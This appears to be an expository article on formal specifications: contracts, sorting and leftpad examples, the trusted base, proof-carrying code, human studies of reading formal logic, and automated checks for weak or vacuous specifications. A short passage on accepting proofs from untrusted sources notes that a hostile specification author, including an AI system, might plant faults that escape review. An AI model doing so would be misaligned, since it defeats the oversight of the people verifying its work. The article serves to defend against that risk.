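# Writing correct formal specifications, and whether an untrusted system can be given the task

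## What a formal specification says and what a proof establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should. An engineer first writes a formal specification, a statement in a precise logical language of what the program must do, and then proves that the program meets it. A separate program, the proof checker, goes through the proof and accepts or rejects it. Researchers have worked on such methods since the 1960s. Most software still goes without them because they are expensive, but some verified programs are in heavy use. *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) lists CompCert, a C compiler that Airbus uses for aircraft control systems; seL4, an operating-system kernel; and HACL*, a cryptographic library that protects communications in Firefox, Chrome and Android. The paper illustrates the expense with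 CompCert, which needed roughly 100,000 lines of proof for 42,000 lines of compiler.

Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that a test suite checks a program on finitely many inputs, while a proof covers all possible inputs.

But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. No proof about the program can show that the specification matches the intent, meaning what people want from the program.

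### Contracts

Most specifications of single functions take the form of a contract with two parts. The precondition, P, states what must hold of the input before the program runs. The postcondition, Q, states what must hold of the result afterwards, usually in relation to the input. If C is the program and C(x) is its result on the input x, the contract is:

> for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, C(x)) holds.

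The form goes back to C. A. R. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which built on earlier work by Floyd and gave rules for proving such statements from a program's text. Hoare's example was a routine that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and as long as y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds one to q. The postcondition is that r is smaller than y and x = r + y × q.

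Hoare called this a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. If y is zero, the loop subtracts zero forever, but the program still meets the contract because Hoare's rules cover only runs that finish. Some later systems rule out such programs by design. Rocq (until recently named Coq), a widely used system for writing and checking proofs, accepts only functions that return a result on every input, so C(x) always exists.

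A contract also doesn't constrain what the program does on inputs that fail the precondition, so the program may crash or return nonsense on them. If no input satisfies the precondition, the contract is vacuous because every program meets it.

### Specifying a sorting function

A function meant to sort a list of numbers needs no precondition, since any list will do. An obvious first try at a postcondition is "the output is in order", which is easy to make precise. *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online Rocq textbook Software Foundations, defines "in order" with three clauses: the empty list is in order; a list with one element is in order; and a longer list is in order if its first element is no larger than its second and the list from the second element on is in order.

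The definition of "in order" is correct, but it is nearly worthless as a specification of sorting because it doesn't require the output to have anything to do with the input. *Sorting algorithms*, a teaching page for the same system, defines a function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list, then gives a valid one-line proof that its output is in order.

The usual fix is to also require that the output be a permutation of the input, meaning that every value occurs the same number of times in both. Weaker requirements allow wrong outputs. For example, if the output only has to be sorted and have the same length and the same set of values as the input, then [1, 1, 3] is accepted for the input [3, 1, 3].

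| Postcondition | A program that meets it | Its result on [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| In order | Return the empty list | [] |
| In order, and as long as the input | Return one zero for each element | [0, 0, 0] |
| In order, with the same values as the input, ignoring repeats | Sort and drop repeats | [1, 3] |
| In order, and a permutation of the input | Any correct sorting program | [1, 3, 3] |

For plain numbers the last line settles the matter, because only one list qualifies for each input.

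The permutation clause is also the harder one to prove. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) reports on groups of students who had to verify two sorting algorithms with an automated tool. Three groups wrote inconsistent specifications, which made their proofs vacuous. All the others could prove that the output was sorted, but they had the most trouble proving that it was a permutation of the input. So an author who specifies only what the tool can easily prove may well require only that the output be sorted, and an empty list satisfies that specification.

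A finite proof can cover infinitely many lists. Insertion sort, the algorithm in both Rocq texts, sorts everything after the first element and then inserts the first element where it belongs. To prove that the output is in order, it is enough to show that the empty list comes out in order and that inserting an element into an ordered list leaves it in order. The result then holds for lists of length one, hence of length two, and so on. A similar argument about counts proves that the output is a permutation of the input.

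*Sorting algorithms* treats elements of any type under any comparison, but its argument about insertion could not be completed without an added hypothesis that, for any two elements, at least one is less than or equal to the other. Whole numbers satisfy this, but floating-point numbers, the usual machine format for fractions, do not, because they include a special value, "not a number", that is not smaller than, equal to or larger than anything. The theorem is true, but it gives no guarantee to someone who sorts a list containing that value.

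### Too weak and too strong

The faults in the table are all of one kind, and a little notation makes it possible to state them exactly. Let a behaviour be a pair consisting of an input and an output. Let S be the set of behaviours that the specification allows, that is, the pairs (x, y) for which either P(x) fails or Q(x, y) holds. Let W be the set of behaviours that the intent allows. Then:

- a specification is too weak if S contains some behaviour outside W, so that it accepts something the intent forbids;
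- a specification is too strong if W contains some behaviour outside S, so that it rejects something the intent allows.

A specification is correct when S and W are the same set. "The output is in order" is too weak, since S then contains the pair of [3, 1, 3] with the empty list. A specification that keeps the permutation clause but requires each element to be strictly larger than the one before is too strong. It allows no output for [3, 1, 3], so no program can meet it. Without the permutation clause, the strict version has both faults, because for [3, 1, 3] it accepts the empty list and rejects [1, 3, 3].

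Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it rejects no valid implementation, meaning it is not too strong, and "complete" if it rejects the incorrect ones, meaning it is not too weak.

Strengthening a precondition weakens a specification, which often confuses people. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2026), a reading for a programming course, describes a specification as a region in the space of all possible programs, and calls one specification stronger than another if fewer programs satisfy it. A stronger postcondition shrinks the region, while a stronger precondition enlarges it because the program has to meet the postcondition on fewer inputs. If someone adds the precondition "the list contains no repeats" to the correct sorting specification, the program that drops repeats satisfies the new specification, and so does a program that sorts every other list but crashes on [3, 1, 3].

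The two faults also tend to come to light differently. When a specification is too strong, an engineer with a good program may find that the proof fails and look for the reason. If some program does meet the excessive demand, though, the only symptom may be wasted effort. A specification that is too weak lets the proof go through, so the engineer has no failed proof to prompt a search for the fault.

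A reader cannot determine any of this from the specification alone, because W depends on who is asking. Suppose a company keeps its employees' records in alphabetical order and sorts them by salary, and two employees earn the same. The specification "in order of salary, and a permutation of the input" allows those two to come out in either order. It is correct if the company does not care about their order, but too weak if the company wants ties to stay alphabetical.

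### Verification, validation and the trusted base

Verification checks that a program meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification matches what people want. A machine can carry out verification because the program and the specification are both formal texts. Validation compares the specification with intentions that people may never have written down. A proof of correctness shows that a program is "correct with respect to the specification", as Brun and colleagues put it, so its value is limited if the specification is wrong or incomplete.

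Writing the intent down formally a second time and proving that the two versions agree is a good check, but it doesn't turn validation into verification, because someone still has to judge whether the second version captures the intent. Software Foundations sets such a proof as an exercise. Its second definition of "in order" compares elements at any two positions instead of neighbours, and requires that if position i comes before position j, the element at i is no larger than the element at j. The student proves that the two definitions are equivalent. A slip in one definition would probably break the equivalence. However, the empty list satisfies both definitions, so the exercise would never reveal that the permutation clause was missing.

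The specification therefore belongs to what engineers call the trusted base: everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean. Hoare already saw that a proof about a program's text carries over to a running machine only if the compiler and the hardware behave as the proof assumes. A fuller list has four entries:

- the top-level specification, meaning the final statement on which users rely, together with every definition it uses (for sorting, the definitions of "in order" and "permutation");
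- the assumptions, which include any axioms, hypotheses such as the one about comparisons, and the expectation that whoever calls the program respects its precondition;
- the logic and the proof checker;
- whatever stands between the text in the proof and the running system, such as the compiler and the processor.

Tools can help with some of these. In Lean, another system for writing and checking proofs, a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the list should contain at most three standard axioms of Lean's logic. An entry named sorryAx means someone left part of the proof unfinished. Proof checkers can also fail. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* describes a fix for a bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any theorem accepted.

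Much of the work lies outside the trusted base. Nobody has to trust the person who wrote the sorting program, or the intermediate claim about insertion, or the search procedures that helped find the proof. If any of them is wrong in a way that matters, the proof checker will reject the final proof. Lean is built this way. Its kernel, a minimal core program, only checks finished proofs, and the tools that build proofs sit outside it. The Lean Language Reference notes that bugs in those tools therefore do not threaten soundness.

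### Accepting a proof from a source nobody trusts

This arrangement lets people use programs and proofs from sources they have no reason to trust. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) gave an early demonstration. An operating system often has to run outside code, and bad code at that level can do serious damage. Necula and Lee have the operating system publish a safety policy. An application supplies its machine code with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy, and the operating system checks the proof before running the code. It consults no outside authority and uses no cryptography. Necula and Lee tested this on several network packet filters, which are small programs that sort network traffic. They wrote the filters by hand in assembly language. Each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check and had to be checked only once. The filters then ran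 without run-time safety checks and were faster than those Necula and Lee built with existing methods.

The main practical difficulty, they found, was producing the proofs, which is the supplier's job. The receiver only has to check that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which a machine can do easily even when the proof took months to find. The supplier's competence and motives don't matter, because an invalid proof fails the check whoever sent it. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) say that Lean suits mathematical work done with AI because it uses the same design, in which a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proofs.

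In Necula and Lee's scheme, the operating system writes the safety policy. If the application could send the policy too, it could send one that every program satisfies, along with a valid proof, and the check would succeed. The strictest procedure in the Lean manual guards against a version of this. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment, and a tool named comparator builds the untrusted proof in isolation, replays it through one or more checkers, and confirms that it proves the theorem the person wrote. According to the manual, the user must still trust the logic, the tool, and the isolation, and must trust that the checkers don't all share a bug and that the statement itself contains no human error or misleading presentation. More engineering, such as adding an independently written checker, can reduce most of these risks. To guard against a mistaken or misleading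 statement, the manual advises investigating the statement and all the definitions it refers to.

Specifications have no equivalent of a proof checker's kernel, which checks a proof against a stated theorem. To check a specification in the same way, a machine would need a full statement of what the specification has to capture, and that statement would be another specification. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only oracle for a specification's correctness.

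The authorship of a specification therefore matters in a way that the authorship of a proof does not. An unreliable specification author makes mistakes unintentionally, while a hostile one may choose faults that will escape review. The Lean manual similarly distinguishes between honest and malicious proofs, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Users can handle such proofs with the stricter procedure, but if the AI system also wrote the theorem statement, comparator has no trusted statement to compare it with.

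## Why the right specification is hard to find

### Intent that nobody has settled

To illustrate how much an ordinary sentence leaves open, Lahiri uses a request for a function that removes duplicates from a list of whole numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the function could return [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], keeping only the numbers that occurred once. A programmer can write a postcondition for either reading and prove a program correct against it, but only the person who made the request can say which of the two programs is wrong.

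That makes the user the only oracle, or source of right answers, and the user may not have an answer ready. Someone who wants one copy of each number will probably say so at once. But they may never have considered whether the remaining 2 should go where the first 2 was or where the last one was, in which case they have no intent on that point until somebody asks.

Asking clients what their system should do is slow. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay by Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, describes typical conversations. The engineer asks whether the specification should allow a certain behaviour, and the client has never thought about that situation. The engineer explains that allowing it means allowing a second behaviour too. The client isn't sure about that one either, and asks how long this will take. At other times the engineer reports that the system doesn't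 match its documentation, and learns that the difference doesn't matter or that the team changed that part six months ago. Tools can identify the questions most worth asking, but they can't answer them.

The lack of an independent oracle also holds back research on the subject. *Specification Engineering*, a report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues on a September 2025 seminar, says that researchers understand little about what makes a specification correct or how to validate one. Validation can take a lot of work. One participant, Pamela Zave, reported that 62 percent of the code in her formal model of network architecture is there only to validate the model.

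### What "length" means

Some requests seem to leave nothing to interpretation, such as a request for "leftpad", a small function that adds a filler character to the left of a text until it reaches a given length. The online project Let's Prove Leftpad collects versions of this function in many languages, each with a formal proof. The central requirement is that the output's length equals the target length or the original text's length, whichever is larger.

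The versions give different results. The table shows how many dashes four of them add when the target length is 10, and how many would be correct if "length" meant the number of characters a reader sees.

| Text | Characters as seen | Java | Haskell and Lean | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treble clef | 9 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Å, stored as a letter plus a ring | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| An Egyptian hieroglyph | 9 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
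| A Hebrew letter with three marks | 9 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| résumé, with each é stored whole | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| résumé, with each é stored as a letter plus an accent | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The differences come from Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers, called code points, to the world's written symbols. One visible character may take several code points. The Haskell and Lean versions count code points, so they add too little padding whenever an accent or mark has its own code point. Java counts 16-bit units. Most code points fit into one unit, but the treble clef and the hieroglyph need two, so Java gets those wrong as well. The Rust version accepts a list of any kind of item, so the caller has to turn the text into a list first. It would match Haskell and Lean if given a list of code points, but a list of bytes produces the results in the last column, which are all wrong.

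The proofs are all valid, but each author took "length" to mean whatever the language's own length function returns, so that is what the proof established. An unproved version that ChatGPT wrote in Swift, which counts characters roughly as readers see them, gets all six texts right.

Even the second column depends on a guess about intent, because the project's requirement doesn't say what the padding is for. People mostly pad text so that columns line up on a screen, where Chinese characters and most emoji are twice as wide as a Latin letter, so counting visible characters would misalign text that contains them. For another purpose, such as filling a fixed-size field in a file, the user might want to count bytes.

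### A text formatter and its corrections

More careful English helps less than one might expect. In a 1969 paper on constructing and proving programs, the computer scientist Peter Naur gave a short English description of a task, which was to arrange the words of a text into lines of limited width. He also gave a program and a proof that it met the description. John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart later found seven errors in the program, some minor and some serious. According to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a commentary on the episode, they partly blamed the description. No machine had checked Naur's proof, so the case isn't a clean example of a sound proof that a program meets a bad specification.

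Goodenough and Gerhart wrote a longer and more precise description, which had gone through several revisions, according to the University of Washington's *CSE503* course notes. Four of its rules are that a new line may start only between words or at the beginning of the output, that a break in the input becomes a single break character in the output, that each line holds as many words as possible, and that no line exceeds the maximum width.

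Meyer (1985), in *On Formalism in Specifications*, treated this corrected text as the best that English could do and looked for faults in it. He sorted the faults of informal specifications into seven "sins" and found six of them in the text. "Silence" means that the text omits some feature of the problem, which tends to make a specification too weak. "Overspecification" means that the text describes a feature of a solution rather than of the problem, which can make a specification too strong. The corrected text overspecifies, for example, by dealing with a special character that marked the end of a text only on certain machines of the day.

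The text was still ambiguous, too, because it requires the output to match the input up to the point of an error but doesn't define that point, which could be the last acceptable letter or the last acceptable word. Meyer also saw a contradiction, because the text describes the input first as a stream of characters and later as a sequence of words. A reader of the 2016 commentary disagrees, arguing that a stream of characters can be *viewed* as a sequence of words. Sixteen years after Naur's paper, a specialist was still reporting faults in the description of a toy problem, and readers disagree about which of them are real.

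Meyer's remedy was to write the specification in mathematics, using sets and relations, and then write a new English description from what he had learned. He thought the English should stay short and leave special cases to the formal text. This removes ambiguity in the sense that a formula has one meaning. But that meaning may still be wrong, as the leftpad programs show, and someone has to notice the error.

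### Software without a specification

Naur's formatter and leftpad at least had tasks that people could describe in a paragraph. Galois argues in an essay that most software has no precise and coherent specification, and that in many cases there is reason to think nobody could write one. Galois compares building a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used C compiler, with building a verified web browser. The compiler would be absurdly expensive, but engineers know how to go about it because they have verified a C compiler before. They couldn't start on the browser, because nobody can say formally what a web browser is.

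The essay's detailed example is PDF, which is hard to specify even though it has a maintained standard, a huge stock of example files and many independent programs that read it. Users blame the program when a file won't open, so every program tries to repair files that break the standard. Each does this slightly differently, and two programs may interpret the same file differently. In a large collection of PDF files, Galois could classify some as clearly good and some as clearly malicious, but it couldn't tell for the majority.

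Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF, working with the association that maintains the standard. By the company's account, the specification neither matches what real PDF readers do nor settles what they ought to do. A specification that followed the standard strictly would be too strong for most users, because it would reject files that people open every day. A specification that accepted every file that some existing reader accepts would also let in malicious files.

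Security requirements are even harder to specify. A requirement on a sorting function describes the output people want, but a security requirement has to exclude everything an attacker could exploit, and nobody has a list of that. Galois, for example, found no clear definition of an insecure PDF document. Engineers usually respond by proving a general property that blocks many attacks at once, including unknown ones. For instance, the Rust compiler guarantees that programs written in the language's safe subset make no memory errors, so nobody has to list the ways to exploit such errors.

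A program can meet its specification and still be open to attacks that the specification doesn't rule out. For example, a password checker might be required to return "yes" exactly when a guess equals the stored password. A program that compares the two letter by letter and stops at the first difference meets this specification. But it runs slightly longer when more of the opening letters are right, so an attacker who can measure the time precisely can work out the password one letter at a time. The specification only relates inputs to outputs, so it doesn't restrict running time. Its author could have added a clause about time, but only after realizing that an attacker might use it.

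### How well people read and write specifications

If the user is the only oracle, finding the right specification depends heavily on whether users can tell what a formal specification means. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described specifications in temporal logic, a family of languages for statements about events over time, as understandable to humans. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

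In one test, 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, each judged 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case had a starting position and a specification, written in signal temporal logic, that restricted how the blue team's robots could move. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for blue. There were three possible answers: yes; no, because no plan can meet the specification; and no, because some plan that meets it lets blue lose.

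Participants averaged 45 percent correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "yes" every time would have scored about 50 percent. Participants tended to say yes, both to valid specifications and to ones that allowed blue to lose. The latter are too weak, a fault that a proof doesn't reveal. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped there, although the question was about all plans.

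Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were equally confident whether they were right or wrong. A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested active learning, a standard teaching method, with and without feedback. Accuracy averaged 65 percent, and neither version did significantly better than no active learning.

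Writing specifications seems to be harder than reading them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied linear temporal logic, a small language that adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. They began after a research talk in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the logic, caught it. A first round with 90 students produced a pool of questions. The later rounds asked people to translate short formulas into English and short English sentences into formulas, with these shares of wrong answers:

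| Participants | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students of applied logic | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met the logic before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who reasoned aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always". For example, a person who wants to say that once x happens, y must hold forever after might write a formula that is too weak because it requires y only at the moments when x holds. In reading formulas, people had the most trouble with "until". In this logic, "red until green" means that the green light will eventually come on, but half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 misread it as allowing red to stay on forever.

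Some answers that differed from the expected one were reasonable. The sentence "Blue will turn on" was supposed to mean that the blue light is on now or later. Several students wrote a formula in which the light is off now and comes on later, and Greenman and colleagues accept this as a reasonable reading. Participants also worked without the tools that would normally let them test a formula's meaning, which may have raised the error rates. Such tools can help even specialists. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) presents *ISO34502-STL*, a set of formulas for dangerous traffic situations. Its authors have backgrounds in logic, but to refine their early attempts they still relied on a debugger that displays examples of what a formula means.

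Programmers can misjudge specifications even when they are written in an everyday programming language rather than in temporal logic, which few programmers ever see. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals. Each saw ten short functions with an English description and a Python postcondition written by a language model, and judged whether the postcondition was correct. They recognised 74 percent of the correct postconditions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

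In this experiment, an "incorrect" postcondition was one that rejected some right answer, so it was too strong. In the worst case, the function returns the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] the right answer is [1], but the postcondition required [1, 1]. Only 10 percent of the participants who saw it noticed the error. Programmers also rated how fully each postcondition described the function, which indicates whether they thought it was too weak. Their ratings of the correct postconditions were only weakly correlated (0.18) with the number of artificial bugs each could detect.

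Plain-English explanations didn't improve the judgments. When an explanation left out part of what the postcondition required, participants were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation. Neither programming experience nor practice in writing such assertions predicted who would do well.

The form of a specification matters somewhat. In a study by Shahar Maoz and Ilia Shevrin, which Chechik and colleagues include, 181 people worked through logical formulas. Removing negations and using fewer operators were among the changes that helped most. A second experiment with 57 people supported an automatic method for rewriting formulas in similar ways.

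These experiments differ from real validation in ways that limit what they show about practice. Participants were new to the tasks and had little at stake, whereas an engineer who validates the same system for years may learn its pitfalls. But the participants also had an easier task, because the researchers supplied the intent. They knew that blue had to win, or had an English description, and only had to compare it with the formal text. A real user often has to work out the intent at the same time.

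### The case that specifications are the easy part

Many people who work with formal methods are less worried. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) points to seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. Kleppmann expects AI systems to take over such proofs, leaving people to write the specification. He says this still takes expertise and careful thought but is "vastly easier and quicker" than writing the proof by hand.

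It is hard to dispute that reading a specification takes less work than reading the program, because a specification can leave out everything about how the program works. "In order, and a permutation of the input" covers every sorting algorithm, however intricate, and a reader can go over those two clauses many times in the time it takes to read one long program. But a short specification can still be wrong. The leftpad requirement fits on a line, and the postcondition that fooled nine programmers in ten was not much longer. Kleppmann calls the risk of losing subtleties in translation between English and formal language manageable. The experiments on reading give some reason to doubt that, at least when people check the translation without help.

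A better argument is that writing a specification improves the intent. Meyer held that formal notation leads people to ask questions they would have missed in an informal description, as his own rewriting of the formatter problem shows. Galois calls it a cliché of the field that writing the specification uncovers most of a system's bugs. On this view, the awkward conversations with clients are the benefit, because each "I haven't thought about that" reveals a decision that a programmer would otherwise have made without asking.

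The evidence for this comes mostly from practitioners' experience, and the explanation may have little to do with logic. Berry and Wing (1984) noticed that building a prototype first also tends to produce good software. They proposed that prototyping and formal methods both work because people have already thought carefully about the problem once before they write the final program. Berry, in *Formal Methods*, later suggested that formal methods help most when the person applying them knows least about the subject, presumably because that person has to ask about everything. If this is right, the benefit goes to whoever does the thinking, and a client who is handed a finished specification gets much less of it.

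The optimistic case holds for only some kinds of software. According to Galois, useful specifications tend to be mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and the outside world, designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small operating-system kernels have specifications like this, and they are also the best-known successes of formal verification. A compiler's main requirement fits in one sentence: the machine code must behave as the source program does. That sentence depends on long definitions of both languages, but people had reasons to settle what those languages mean before anyone tried to verify a compiler.

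Large systems are harder to specify, even when their parts are well specified. Michael Whalen of Amazon Web Services told the 2025 seminar that his company is perhaps the world's largest user of automated reasoning, all of which starts from specifications. He said the grand challenge is to write specifications that span many services and establish properties customers care about.

In browsers, word processors and most business software, engineers can still specify a part, such as memory handling or one critical calculation, and test the rest. Galois expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because no tool can determine what people want.

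## Faults in specifications and the checks that find them

Tools can find many faults in a specification, sometimes by examining only the specification itself, but each check misses some faults.

### Altering correct outputs

A group of researchers had GPT-4 and other language models solve a set of simple exercises in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. For each exercise, the model wrote a program and a contract. The researchers kept the pairs that the verifier accepted, read the contracts, and labelled each one wrong, weak or strong. One exercise was to find the elements that two arrays share. Its contract had two clauses:

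- every element of the result occurs in both arrays;
- no element occurs in the result twice.

The reviewers labelled this contract strong, although a program that always returns an empty list satisfies both clauses whatever the arrays contain. The contract omits the requirement that every element found in both arrays must be in the result. Changing one "implies" in the formal text to "if and only if" would have added this requirement.

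Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, exposed this fault automatically by running tests on the contract instead of the program. The tests are a finite set T of pairs (i, o), where o is a correct output for the input i. Two measures then apply to a postcondition Q:

- Q is sound with respect to T if Q(i, o) holds for every pair in T;
- the completeness of Q with respect to T is the fraction of altered pairs (i, o′) that Q rejects, where o′ is a changed version of o.

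These measures are finite versions of the soundness and completeness defined earlier. The first detects contracts that are too strong, and the second detects those that are too weak.

In the shared-elements exercise, one test has the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10] and the correct output [4, 5]. The contract accepts [4, 5] and rejects the altered output [6], because 6 isn't in the second array. But it also wrongly accepts [4] and [5], each of which leaves out a shared element. Its completeness score was 0.6.

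Lahiri's tool could handle 64 of the collection's 153 contracts. With a few exceptions, those that reviewers had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. At least two other "strong" contracts turned out to be too weak. One was for a function that finds the largest difference between any two elements of a list. It only required the result to be at least as large as every such difference, so returning a million would usually satisfy it.

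Three "strong" contracts failed the soundness test because the tests were wrong. Someone had copied them incorrectly from another language, and one gave the cube of 5 as 25. A failed test shows only that the contract and the example disagree, so a person has to find out which is wrong.

The completeness score depends on which wrong outputs the tool tries. Suppose a ticket costs 0, 5 or 10 euros depending on the passenger's age, and the postcondition requires only that the price be 0, 5 or 10. A program that charges a child the adult fare would satisfy it. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) alters a whole number by adding or subtracting 1 or 2, or by replacing it with 0. If the correct price is 5, this nearly useless postcondition rejects four of the five altered prices (3, 4, 6 and 7) and accepts only 0. Misu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't expose a postcondition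 that merely lists the possible results. Lahiri argues that altered outputs should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems actually make, which are harder to produce than small changes to a number.

An altered output can also be correct by accident. If the order of the shared elements doesn't matter, [5, 4] is as correct as [4, 5], and a tool that counted it as wrong would penalise a correct contract for accepting it. This is one reason to report the fraction of alterations that the contract rejects instead of requiring it to reject them all.

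A tool may also be unable to tell whether a contract accepts an output. Contracts often contain phrases such as "for every number", which a computer can't evaluate by trying every case, so Lahiri uses the Dafny verifier to try to prove that the contract accepts the output. If the proof fails, the contract may reject the output, or the verifier may have missed a valid proof. Lahiri treats the failure as a rejection because the verifier has just completed a nearly identical proof for the correct output. Misu and colleagues instead try to prove acceptance and rejection separately, and they leave the case out if neither proof succeeds within five minutes.

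This precaution matters in practice. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several hundred Lean specifications and recorded 469 that did not pass. For 357 of these, the testing software itself had reported an error. One specification, for removing duplicates from a list and sorting it, scored zero on every test although it appears to be correct.

An older approach, borrowed from software testing, alters the program instead of its outputs. The tool makes many slightly broken versions of a correct program and counts how many fail to verify against the contract. Misu and colleagues tried this on a contract for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The precondition was too strict because it allowed only characters from "A" to "z" in the computer's ordering, which excludes "+" and "~". The postcondition was too loose. It required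 only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so "q" could become "B".

Of 33 broken versions, 36 percent failed against this contract, compared with 94 percent for an exact contract and 9 percent for an empty one. Removing the bad precondition raised this score, the share that failed, only from 36 to 39 percent. The score ranks the contracts sensibly but doesn't show an author which clause to change. It also counts failures that have nothing to do with the contract. In a sample of 55 contracts, only 27 percent of the failures came from a postcondition that ruled out what the broken program did, and the rest were timeouts and other failed proofs. Still, on those 55 contracts the score correlated better with human ratings of completeness (0.72) than a score based on altered outputs did (0.45).

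Misu and colleagues also had two doctoral students rate 100 verified contracts without seeing any scores. An automatic verdict based on correct and altered outputs agreed with the students about the adequacy of 67 of the contracts. Most of the disagreements came from preconditions that reject valid inputs. The method is therefore useful for sorting through thousands of contracts but a poor basis for trusting any one of them.

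### Proving that only one output qualifies

A different check for weakness needs no examples. The engineer tries to prove that the contract never accepts two different outputs for the same input:

> for all x, y and z, if P(x), Q(x, y) and Q(x, z) hold, then y = z.

*Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (2025), which treats programs and specifications as the same kind of object, calls a program deterministic when its postcondition is a function in the mathematical sense.

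The shared-elements contract fails the check because it accepts both [] and [4] for the arrays above. The contract for the largest difference also fails, because it accepts every sufficiently large number. The check finds both faults without being given a correct answer, and the failed proof leads to a specific pair of outputs that an engineer can show to the client.

The repaired shared-elements contract fails too, because it accepts both [4, 5] and [5, 4]. This is a fault only if the client cares about order. If order doesn't matter, the engineer can instead prove the weaker statement that any two accepted outputs contain the same elements.

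Lahiri considered a version of this check that determines, for one test at a time, whether the contract accepts the correct output and no other. Lahiri preferred to use altered outputs for two reasons. The one-test version gives only a yes or a no, so a nearly correct contract gets the same result as one that allows any output. It also fails correct contracts that deliberately allow several outputs. Both objections matter when scoring thousands of contracts automatically, but they matter less to an engineer who is working on a single contract and can look at each failure.

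A contract can pass the check and still be wrong. "The output is the empty list" passes because it allows exactly one output for every input. The leftpad contracts that count code points also allow only one output, but it is wrong for many texts. A contract that allows no output passes too, because there are never two outputs to compare. For this reason, the version of sorting that requires each element to be strictly larger than the one before passes on any list with repeats.

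### Preconditions that exclude the inputs that matter

Every check so far concerned outputs, and a contract can do well on all of them while applying to no input whatsoever. Nair and colleagues built a small demonstration around the requirement "given an integer x, return any integer y greater than x". They wrote several contracts with known faults and tested each on the inputs −1, 0 and 1. For each input, x + 1 and x + 2 served as correct outputs, and x and x − 1 as wrong ones. These are six of their contracts:

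| Precondition | Postcondition | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | y > x | All | All | All |
| Always true | y ≥ x | All | Half | All |
| Always true | y = x + 1 | Half | All | All |
| Always true | Never true | None | All | All |
| x > 0 | y > x | All | All | One third |
| Never true | y > x | All | All | None |

The last contract gets perfect scores for its outputs because those tests check only the postcondition. Its precondition never holds, so the contract is vacuous, but only the last column shows this. Nair and colleagues wrote these contracts by hand to test their measures and did not measure how often such preconditions occur in practice.

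A simple safeguard is to require the author to give one input that satisfies the precondition. This catches the fault in the last row of the table but not the one in the row above it, where x = 1 satisfies the precondition but the contract still leaves out −1 and 0. To find that fault, someone has to list the inputs the program must handle.

Misu and colleagues test whether a precondition accepts every listed input on which the program works and rejects every listed input on which it fails. They count a wrong output as rejected only if the precondition accepts the input, so the last contract in the table would score zero for completeness under their rules.

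Misu and colleagues found an extreme case of the fault in Houdini, a tool that predates large language models. Houdini fills in templates to produce many candidate clauses for a program, then deletes every clause that the verifier can refute. It produced contracts that verified for 94 percent of the methods in one collection of Java code and 67 percent in another, more than any of the language-model approaches. But a verifier never refutes a precondition, because it assumes that preconditions hold. Houdini therefore kept all its candidate preconditions, including ones that contradicted each other. In 90.7 percent of its verified contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input they tried.

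Hardware engineers met this problem decades ago in model checking, where a tool explores every state that a model of a system can reach and checks whether a temporal-logic formula holds. If a mistake in the model prevents any request from arriving, the formula "whenever a request arrives, an acknowledgement follows" holds, and the tool reports success. The formula itself may be good, and the problem appears only when the tool checks it against a particular system.

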